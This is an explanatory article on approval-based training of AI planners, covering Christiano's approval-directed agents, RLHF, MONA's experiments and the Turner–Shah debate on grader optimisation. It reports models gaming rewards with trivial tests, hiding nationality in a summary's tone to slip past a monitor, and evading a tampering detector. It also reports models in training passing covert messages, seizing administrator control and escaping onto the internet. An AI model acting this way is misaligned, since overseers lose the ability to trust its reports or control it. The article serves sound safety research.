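# Approval-based training of AI planners and the pressure to make proposals look acceptable

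## What does it mean to train an AI planner on approval?

Approval-based training rewards an AI system when an overseer judges its proposed actions to be good. The outcomes of those actions do not affect the reward. AI safety researchers have discussed the method since the 2010s as an alternative to rewarding results, because a system rewarded for results may learn to get them by means nobody wanted.

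Approval-based training suits planners, which are AI systems that propose a course of action for someone or something else to accept or reject. A person, group or AI model, called the overseer, judges each proposal, and this judgement becomes the planner's reward. It is called an approval reward because it depends on how good the overseer expects the proposal to be.

This kind of training usually uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Normally the algorithm also credits an action with rewards that arrive many steps later, which is how a chess program can learn to sacrifice a piece to win the game later.

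Suppose a hospital asks a planner how to move its patient records to a new server over a weekend. The planner proposes to stop new entries on Friday evening, copy the database overnight, check the copy on Saturday and switch the wards over on Sunday. If something goes wrong, staff will run a rollback to put the old server back into service. According to a maintenance log available to the planner, nobody has ever tested the rollback. The planner can mention this in its proposal or leave it out.

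A developer who rewards results would let the move go ahead, in the real hospital or in a simulation, and reward the planner if the records work on Monday morning. A developer who rewards approval would have the overseer score the proposal on Thursday and base the reward on that score, whatever happened at the weekend. Results are hard evidence, but they don't show risks that never come true. If the copying goes smoothly, nobody needs the rollback, and the planner gets full reward for a plan that could not have recovered from a failure. An overseer who has the log could mark the plan down every time, but one without it depends on the planner to mention the risk.

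Rewarding results also leaves room for cheating. If the hospital judges the move by the number of error messages on Monday, a plan that switches off the error messages scores as well as a plan that moves the records correctly. Researchers call this reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training method that combines short-sighted optimisation with an overseer's far-sighted approval, uses the term for an agent that earns a high reward in a way its designer would object to if the designer understood what was going on. This definition also covers rewards based on approval. A proposal that scores well because it does not mention the untested rollback is reward hacking if the hospital would have refused it after reading the log.

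### Christiano's approval-directed agent

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a system of this kind in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, which is available on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In the essay, a human called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action after long consideration, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

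A follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, states the rule formally and contrasts it with the usual agent design. An approval-directed agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator, on reflection, would consider *a* a good action. A goal-directed agent instead picks the action with the highest expected U, where U is a utility function that assigns a value to each way the world might turn out.

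A goal-directed chess program plays moves that are good, including moves no human understands. Arthur, an approval-directed agent, plays moves that Hugh, his overseer, thinks are good. In Christiano's account, an action has to look good to both of them before Arthur takes it, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

Hugh might then wonder why he should not do the job himself. Christiano answers that the rating is hypothetical, so Hugh does not have to rate each action; Arthur only has to predict the rating he would give. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that would not be worth hours of a real person's time. He can also rate smaller steps, such as how a chess program searches through possible moves, instead of the move it chooses. A program that makes billions of such small choices can be much more capable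 than Hugh. The imagined Hugh may have powerful computers, assistants and even the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight fits poorly with an approval reward in the sense used here, which has to be based on what the overseer expects beforehand.

### Why prefer it to an agent with goals?

Christiano's first reason is that the designer has to get less right at the start. Giving a powerful agent a goal requires specifying what counts as a good future, and an overseer who judged outcomes directly would in principle have to evaluate the whole future of the universe. Christiano thought this was overkill for the systems people would build in the near term. An overseer who judges actions can start with a simple agent, and the two can become more capable together as long as the overseer recognises a good improvement at each stage.

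The same gradualism guards against what he calls lock-in. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may never correct it, because judged by that goal, nothing needs correcting. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent instead does whatever its overseer would most approve of, and it will change its own design or accept a new overseer if the current one approves.

Christiano argued that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully" when their designers make a mistake. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposed actions only superficially, the agent will do sloppy work, and Hugh would quickly notice the sloppiness unless he had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, could work against its users and have reason to cover up the problem.

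That exception is important, and it looks too narrow. In the hospital example, an overseer who approves a proposal that doesn't mention the rollback has approved a clear and competent plan, but has not deliberately approved any concealment. The information that would have changed their mind was in a log they did not read, and the weekend's work will not reveal it unless the move goes wrong.

The way the overseer assigns scores also matters, even when the overseer is attentive. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has a 99% chance of earning the 1, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should reserve high ratings for crossings that Arthur had good grounds to think safe, and should penalise a wrong crossing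 far more than excessive caution. If crossing a sound bridge earns 1, waiting earns 0.995 and driving onto a failing bridge earns 0, the expected rating for driving is 0.99, so Arthur waits. Both versions of Hugh are honest and well informed, but they differ in their approval standard, or how demanding the overseer is: the score a proposal must reach, the checks it must pass and the penalty for a known risk.

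Christiano said he did not know whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, or whether designers could define approval by examples alone. His most serious doubt was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour developing inside it.

The 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* tries to rescue the idea of the approval-directed agent while rejecting iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the scheme by which Christiano hoped to build such agents, with each generation of AI helping humans to train the next. Its argument, taken from the researcher Abram Demski, is about when the human judges the agent's plan. An agent that aims for a high evaluation from a human has an incentive to manipulate that human, because the manipulated human will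 later give a high score. If the human judges the plan before the agent acts on it, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score, and the agent does not carry it out.

The post describes two difficulties. No human could inspect the enormous number of plans an advanced system considers, so a learned model has to judge them in the human's place, and its judgments may differ from the person's. The human may also lack the knowledge to evaluate a plan. The hospital case shows a more ordinary difficulty. The overseer would certainly reject a plan to mislead them if it were labelled as one, but the proposal they receive describes a server move.

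### From an idea to a training method

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, published on Arbital, later described a procedure that a programmer could implement. A learner, A, proposes each action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner, B, decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't object, the action goes ahead. If B objects, a human operator investigates with help from other approval-directed agents, then gives A +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate. A doesn't know in advance which proposals the human will see, so it learns to act as if the human would see all of them.

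The scheme depends on hopes that Christiano spelled out. He hoped that the systems would be nearly as good at explaining an action as at choosing it, and that the operator and their assistants could tell from the explanation whether the action does what the operator wants. He also hoped that A could not learn actions that are useless but immune to criticism. He added that more sophisticated systems may find unintended ways of getting the user to express approval. In the hospital's case, B is the main safeguard, but it helps only if it also has the maintenance log.

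Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have gone through a simpler version of approval training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people without special expertise to compare pairs of short stretches of an agent's behaviour, then trained the agent on those comparisons without access to the task's reward function. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. Some new behaviours took only about an hour of human time. Developers then applied the technique to text, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues call it the standard paradigm for aligning language models with human preferences.

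RLHF on text is a form of approval reward because the rater judges an answer by reading it. If the answer contains advice, nobody waits to see whether the advice worked. RLHF falls short of Christiano's design because it uses the rater's actual opinion instead of what Hugh would say after hours of thought. One consequence is reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues cite the example of sycophancy, in which the model tells users what they are likely to want to hear because human raters have scored such answers well.

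There is still a good argument for approval, because judging is easier than making. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers training a model to maximise the approval of a human who has AI help. If people recognise good ideas more readily than they come up with them, the model can offer ideas no human would have thought of and the human can still pick out the sound ones. A hospital's head of IT who could never have written a migration plan might well spot a bad one. Hubinger's counterargument is that a model may produce ideas that are convincing but bad. If the flaws show at once, the developers will see the problem, but if they take a long time to show, approval training can look much better than it is. An untested rollback, for example, does no harm until somebody needs it.

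### The planner in an open agency

A planner trained on approval makes most sense as part of a larger system, and the researcher Eric Drexler has given the best-known description of one, which he calls an "open agency". He proposes it as an alternative to the single agent that, he argues, discussions of AI risk usually picture, which has goals, forms plans internally and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models produce a range of proposals in response to a request. Most are discarded, and a variety of critics help humans compare the rest. Other agents, with limited tasks, budgets and schedules, carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while independent monitors watch the results and feed them into revisions. Drexler has in mind large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent is enough for narrow tasks like driving a car.

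In the hospital, the planner writes the proposal. A database engineer and perhaps a second AI model look for faults, the head of IT decides, and technicians do the work with their scripts. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that dividing the work this way does not imply anything about the ability of whatever fills them. One very capable model could fill several, for example by both writing the migration plan and reviewing it.

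Drexler suggests that methods like RLHF could fit models to roles in an open agency, where the structure limits the damage from any remaining faults. Separating the roles does limit a planner considerably, since it cannot touch the server or switch off the error messages. It affects the world only if the overseer accepts its plan, and others can inspect the plan first, which they could not do if it existed only inside a single agent. Drexler remarks in passing that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

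But the arrangement also concentrates the training pressure on the proposal, because the planner's reward depends on a document and on what the overseer makes of it. The planner can raise its score by improving the plan or by presenting it better. Presentation here means anything that raises a proposal's chance of approval without making the plan safer or better, such as a confident tone, a tidy schedule, or silence about the rollback. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia, reports that Christiano warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them.

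The natural response is to judge proposals more strictly. Suppose the hospital's overseer rejects any proposal with a known and untreated risk. A planner that mentions the untested rollback used to pass with a slightly lower score, but now it fails, so training will push it towards proposals that pass. It could add a rollback test on Friday afternoon, which would take the technicians several hours and make the weekend safer. It could also delete the sentence about the log, which takes no work and earns the same reward if the overseer never reads the log. Whether approval-based training can be relied on depends on whether stricter judging leads to safer plans or only to proposals that look more acceptable.

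## How does MONA work, and what does it not prevent?

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns Christiano's approval-directed agent into a practical training method. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it at a machine learning conference in 2025. The method is myopic, or short-sighted, because it rewards each action only for itself, so the agent has no reason to prepare anything for later. The overseer provides the foresight by including in each action's reward a forecast of how useful that action will be for the rest of the task.

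### Hacks that take several steps

Farquhar and colleagues classify reward hacking by how many actions it needs. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, and at least two of those steps are necessary for the high reward but not sufficient on their own.

A planner that leaves the untested rollback out of its proposal to the hospital commits a single-step hack, because the hack involves only one document and one score. For a multi-step version, suppose the hospital asks for two documents. On Tuesday the planner drafts the checklist that the head of IT will use to judge the move, and on Thursday it submits the plan. If the checklist doesn't mention the rollback, the plan can leave it out and still pass. The incomplete checklist helps the planner only if a weak plan follows,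 and that plan would fail a complete checklist.

Hacks of this kind are harder to spot because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Reinforcement learning can also lead an agent into situations no human has seen before. In the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to the best players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, since everyone agrees on who has won. Where the reward is flawed, a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't reliably tell which.

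Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by changing the reward when they notice a hack, which the MONA paper calls patching. Patching works only on hacks that somebody notices. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, whether or not anyone can recognise them. The overseer then only has to catch single-step hacks.

### Reward now and reward later

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

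r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that comes next, and E[v(s′)] is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with distant rewards counting for less. An agent learns to plan because of this second term. MONA removes it and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first part, rᴵ, is again the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the approval reward, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

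In an invented example, the overseer scores a full checklist at 0.9 on Tuesday and a short one at 0.7. The expected score for Thursday's plan is 0.6 after a full checklist and 1.0 after a short one. Ordinary training adds the two days' scores, which gives 1.5 for the full checklist and 1.7 for the short one, so the planner learns to write short checklists. Under MONA, only Tuesday's score counts toward Tuesday's choice, so the planner learns to write full ones. It still learns how to write Thursday's plan from Thursday's score.

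MONA requires a small change to the training code. In their neural network experiments, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into separate one-step episodes, added the approval reward where the environment did not already supply it, and ran the usual algorithm on the result.

The MONA paper states the effect as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. The paper finds these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects, then looking for paths from the agent's action, through the quantity in question, to a reward that counts towards that action's training. Under ordinary training, the agent has a control incentive over the state its action immediately affects, the immediate reward, and every later state and reward. Under MONA,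 it has one only over the immediately affected state, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action still changes later states, but nothing that happens there affects how training scores the action.

In one example, an agent whose job is to make money online discovers that it can send people malicious software. Its developers scan all outgoing code and penalize the agent during training whenever the scanner finds something. An agent that learns from the final profit may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA has no reason to do this, even if the overseer never thinks of compression, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

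The theorem covers only incentives, so it doesn't rule out hacks that training didn't reward. The MONA paper notes that a step that looks good now may happen to set up a hack that the agent then stumbles on. It also cites the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model may plan ahead for reasons of its own, whatever its training rewarded.

### Three experiments

The DeepMind team built three small settings where a multi-step hack was possible. They trained agents in each setting with both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, using the same feedback, so any difference came from whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps.

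One experiment resembles the hospital checklist. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A second copy of Flash scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Flash was already good at such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

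After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested a list that was already sorted, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on good tests that the team had held back. Although the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, its code sorted the list and did better on the held-back tests. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Because the overseer ignored coverage, MONA didn't reward thorough tests here and only stopped rewarding thin ones.

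In the second setting, Flash processed invented loan applications. It first summarised the relevant factors, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. Another copy of Flash acted as a monitor and penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. The team designed the data so that comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always gave it, because the right answer was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average 0.4 at most.

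Under ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh teacher's finances favourably and warned that the English teacher had almost no money left after expenses. To check this, the team changed only the nationality on the applications. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed at about 0.4.

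The monitor's penalty had little to do with this result. In one run, the team accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think that Flash already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this limited what it tried.

In the loan experiment, the penalty for what the model revealed was accidentally a bonus, yet concealment still appeared. The experiment is therefore not evidence that penalising a model for what it reveals teaches it to conceal. The pressure came from the reward for the final decision, which rose whenever information about nationality got through the summary by any route.

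The third setting is a toy problem on a 4×4 grid, based on one that the researcher Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. An agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so the designers expect one point per game. But an agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can score twice. The problem is small enough for a computer to work out the best strategy for any planning horizon, so the team could vary how far ahead the agent optimised and how accurate the approval it received was.

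The agent learned to block the camera when trained with longer horizons, but not with MONA, which uses a horizon of one step. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but there was still a range of horizons in which it did so without blocking the camera. The team also started one neural network agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, as well as what the agent happens to try.

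In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try colluding, in one case by using an opening bid of 0.0001 as a signal, but they ended up bidding to their limits under both ordinary training and MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

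The team designed the three successful settings to contain a hack that ordinary training would find, and the two with language models lasted only two steps each. The experiments show that MONA removes the incentive to hack when it exists, but they don't measure how often it exists in the training of commercial models.

### Where the approval comes from

The method depends on the approval rᴬ, and Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce it. These options range roughly from the safest to one with no safety benefit, according to how much the approval depends on what the agent achieves.

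1. The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action if it would help them do so. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows more, because the overseer need not be able to complete the plan. The authors expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in the experiments above.
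3. The overseer hands the question to a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. A trader might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the hack unknowingly.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the result. This rules out hacks that the overseer would hardly ever complete, but the agent can nudge the overseer into completing one by mistake.
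5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result. The incentives are close to those of ordinary training, except that the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.
6. The overseer lets the task play out in the real environment and does the same calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would do. This is ordinary training under another name.

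The team tried basing approval on outcomes in the loan setting. They used a roll-out, in which a frozen model (one that was no longer learning) made the loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its later self, since it took no part in the decision, but the reward hacking came back. The model in training encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

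A separate test helps explain why. Early in ordinary training, a frozen model could exploit the slanted summaries almost as well as the model that wrote them, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. The steps adapted to each other only later. Basing approval on a roll-out therefore directly rewards the simpler form of the hack at the first step. In the hospital, it would mean scoring Thursday's plan by simulating the weekend. The plan would earn approval for whatever made the simulated weekend go well, whether or not the head of IT could see why.

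A reward that comes only at the end of a long task doesn't show which steps helped, so using outcomes to reward individual steps is still attractive. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that assigns credit to individual steps after the task is finished. MONA rules this out because approval must not depend on observed consequences. It also rules out hindsight feedback, a rival approach in which overseers see a simulated outcome before they rate an answer.

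The approval in the camera experiment was unrealistically good because the team calculated it from a policy that already did the job correctly, which no real overseer has. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with a learned approval. Two simple statistical models estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to the camera-blocking hack, and the approval was the difference between these probabilities.

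Heath compared this with results for a neural network agent that DeepMind had already released. In those results, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. Under MONA with ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath's best run with a learned approver also had no hacking, but the agent showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of games and mostly failed at the task.

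The runs were too small to show much more than that the software works. They lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that can barely push a block into a hole has little chance of blocking a camera first, so the 0% may come from incompetence. As Heath says, longer training could bring back either the competence or the hacking. The result does show that the practical problem is building an approver good enough to teach the task.

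### What the agent can still gain

The theorem leaves the agent with a control incentive over the approval, among other things. Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent trained with MONA can gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. It no longer gains by influencing the ratings it will receive later.

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), measured how often agents tamper with their own feedback. The agents collected apples in a simulated room. The program recorded feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same room, so an agent could raise its score by pushing a block. Agents under standard reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of games, compared with 18% for agents trained to maximize only immediate approval. The approval-trained agents never went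 looking for the blocks, but pushed one if they came across it on the way to the apples.

To remove the remaining incentive, the researchers decoupled the approval from the action carried out. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and learns only from a rating of the other. Suppose the action it carries out shoves a block and adds 5 to the reading. Those 5 points go to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average they favour no action over any other, and the agent learns what it would have learned from untampered ratings. In the corresponding version, tampering fell from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that learned directly from the true rewards.

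The team also tried punishing tampering. They trained a detector that caught an earlier agent in 98% of games, then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of games.

Decoupling protects the rating from tampering between the overseer and the agent, but does little to stop a planner from making its proposals look better than they are. Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer's ratings are accurate and that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. They concede that the second assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. The first assumption fails when a well-presented proposal misleads the overseer. The head of IT's high score for the migration plan reaches the planner intact, but it is wrong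 because the head of IT never learned about the rollback.

Making a proposal look more acceptable than it is counts as single-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot solve. In their coding setting, the model could hack the reward in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A model can also be sycophantic in a single answer.

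Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. For most agents the explanation is optional, because the overseer can look at the action itself, such as a click or a line of code. But a planner's action is a document meant to convince someone, so the planner can hardly avoid arguing for it and always faces this risk.

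The MONA paper suggests two ways to address single-step reward hacking. One is to make each step short enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Single-step hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones, and a short step can do less damage. The other is to combine MONA with scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping people judge work they could not judge unaided. The paper presents MONA as a way to turn the problem of multi-step hacking into the easier problem of single-step hacking, which still needs solving.

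Shorter steps would help the hospital to some extent. If the planner proposed the copying, the checks, the switch and the rollback separately, the head of IT would have one page to read about the rollback and might well ask when somebody last tested it. But if nobody asks, the answer stays in the maintenance log, and a one-page proposal can omit it as easily as a ten-page one. Shortening the steps helps more when the overseer struggles with a plan's complexity than when the overseer lacks a fact that the planner has. Choosing short enough steps also becomes harder as systems become more capable, because each step has to be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm in one go. According to the MONA paper, nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

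### The cost in performance, and larger models

An agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained on the whole task. It can't discover strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee, whether those strategies are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to find with MONA.

The loss in performance need not be large. If the approval equals the value of each action under the best possible strategy, MONA provably finds that strategy. If it equals the value of each action assuming a certain expert takes over afterwards, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can always pick the expert's action and departs from it only when another scores higher. An agent trained to imitate the expert could at best match them. This is the formal counterpart of Hubinger's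 point that judging something is easier than making it.

Designers can also choose an intermediate horizon, so that the agent optimises over the next few steps and approval covers the rest. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks. There are exceptions even in very simple problems. In one constructed example, an agent that looked one step ahead scored 91, while one that looked two steps ahead scored −91.

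The 2025 MONA paper argued that current systems probably didn't yet need MONA enough to justify its drawbacks, because developers could still detect reward hacking and patch it before it caused a catastrophe. It advised developers to try closer monitoring first, except for safety properties so important that even rare disguised failures would be intolerable.

Events in 2026 have made the advice to patch look weaker. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that exploits now tend to be more complex and take more steps. In one case, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It patched the weaknesses and continued training,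 but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They later broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

MONA was designed for hacks like these, which took many steps and continued despite patching. It is unclear whether it would have prevented them. Developers train such agents on long tasks because success is easy to check at the end but hard to predict step by step. MONA would require an overseer to forecast the value of each step in work that few people can follow.

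Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a language model larger than Gemini 1.5 Flash, or on a language-model task longer than two steps. Heath's small study of the camera grid seems to be the only direct follow-up from 2026. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and also leaves training over multiple turns to future work, while noting that exploitation may become more pronounced in longer tasks.

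## Will a planner trained on approval look for its overseer's mistakes?

A planner trained with MONA gains nothing by influencing its later ratings, but it still gains if its overseer overrates the current proposal. It may simply write the kind of proposal that has scored well before, without looking for ways to be overrated. Or it may study its overseer, work out what they tend to overlook, and write with that in mind. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that several well-known designs for safe AI, including Christiano's approval-directed agent, call for a planner that studies its overseer in this way, although their designers don't intend it.

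### An agent that aims at its grade

Turner considers designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. Suppose the designers want a plan that produces as many diamonds as possible, so they train the actor to propose plans that the grader expects to yield many diamonds. If the training works perfectly and the actor ends up aiming only for high grades, it is indifferent to diamonds. An odd plan that confused the grader into giving an enormous score would serve the actor's aim better than an honest plan for a diamond factory. Turner uses the term "grader optimisation" for aiming at a high score from an evaluator instead of at what the designers wanted the evaluator to measure.

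He illustrates it with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. Suppose she can make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. While she is cleverer than he is, both versions of the boy do their homework. But as the boy who cares about evaluations learns how his mother thinks, he realises that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher marks to days he spends near the teacher. Eventually he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, his model of his mother returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to exploit these errors in her judgment.

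The boy never interferes with his mother's real ratings, because he only consults his idea of what she would think. Turner stresses that the grader could be a hypothetical question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after some thought. This problem therefore differs from the tampering that Uesato and colleagues studied, where agents pushed blocks to change a recorded score.

A better planner is more likely to find plans that its grader overrates, because of an effect called the optimiser's curse. When someone picks the best-looking of several options, they tend to pick one they have overrated, since an error in its favour helped it come top. The effect is usually small among three options. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and an agent that searches widely among them will reach some that the grader badly misjudges. Turner was about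 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

Turner therefore urged researchers to give up on schemes that motivate an agent to get high outputs from a grader. He included approval-directed agents, but thought the problem could be milder for them because Christiano's Arthur chooses one action at a time, and there are far fewer possible actions than plans. Turner expects the problem to be fairly mild if Arthur has only a handful of options, but he expects a smart agent to find and exploit seriously misleading actions if each one can be as detailed as a three-paragraph description in English.

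A grader optimiser writing the hospital's migration proposal might work out that the head of IT checks the schedule line by line but skims the appendices, and put the untested rollback in an appendix. It might also notice that the head of IT trusts any plan that follows the software supplier's guide, and cite the guide on every page.

### An agent that values the thing itself

Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds directly. It still has to judge its own plans and can overrate one by mistake. But it has no reason to search for plans that it would overrate, because they would produce fewer diamonds. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it will avoid lines of thought that are likely to fool it.

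Turner also thinks that the agent's values don't have to be perfect. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. A grader, by contrast, has to be right about every plan the actor might find. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading extremely hard and unnecessary, and argues that it's easy to think of plausible ways to train an agent without it.

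This kind of planner would care about the patient records. It would mention the untested rollback, or add a test, because a failed move without a rollback could lose the records. If it overlooked the log entry, it would want the head of IT to catch the mistake.

The researcher Wei Dai doubted that caring about the right things gives enough protection. People care about real things and consider only a few plans at a time, yet they fall for scams and join cults, and some invent crazy ideologies themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does, and so encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most such cases somebody else had shaped the idea to win people over. He accepted that people sometimes fall for bad ideas, and said Dai's examples had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had thought. But he maintained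 that an agent that occasionally stumbles on a misleading plan is much safer than one that looks for such plans.

### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who later co-wrote the MONA paper, agreed that Turner had found an important problem for any system that searches a large space of plans and carries out the one with the highest rating. He disagreed that designers should therefore abandon such systems, and wanted to know what the alternative was and why it would avoid the same problem.

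In Shah's view, any AI that does useful work must select its plans strongly for something, and what it selects for is influenced by the information people give it about what is good. If that process goes slightly wrong, strong selection turns a small error into a bad outcome. The error appears when a grader optimiser tricks its evaluator, or when an agent's own values differ from the ones its designers intended.

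Shah added a third son to the example of the mother. This son values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. An agent meant to value diamonds can go wrong in the same way. The designers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook them for real ones, and so teach the agent to value the pictures. Or they might reward the agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which led to diamonds during training, and later find that it is filling the universe with clear quartz.

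This reply applies to the hospital. Suppose the developers follow Turner's advice and try to produce a planner that cares about the patient records. They reward it for proposals that seem to protect the records, but they haven't read the maintenance log either, so they will reward some proposals with an untested rollback. The planner may come to value orderly migrations instead of the recoverable ones they wanted. Developers who don't know which plans are safe will have this problem with either design.

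Shah also argued that a grader, like values, can be imperfect, as long as it is robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its flaws. Besides the finished plan, the grader could examine all the reasoning that went into it, or even the model's entire training history. A good grader would refuse any plan that made the AI much more capable without improving the grader to match. A head of IT who could read the planner's working notes would see that it had opened the maintenance log and would probably ask why the proposal didn't mention it.

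Dai offered a comparison that supports Shah on this point. Charitable funders read many proposals, some written to exploit the funder's weaknesses, but nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed, and funders respond by making their evaluation harder to fool. Turner answered that funders have to do this because the world already contains people who seek status and power, and that someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to put such applicants into it.

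### Where the exchange ended

Another researcher, Charles Foster, sided with Turner by comparing the problems designers must solve under each approach. He argued that they must get the intended aim into the agent whether they are building a grader optimiser or an agent with the right values, but that making grader optimisation safe also requires a grader that the agent can't exploit.

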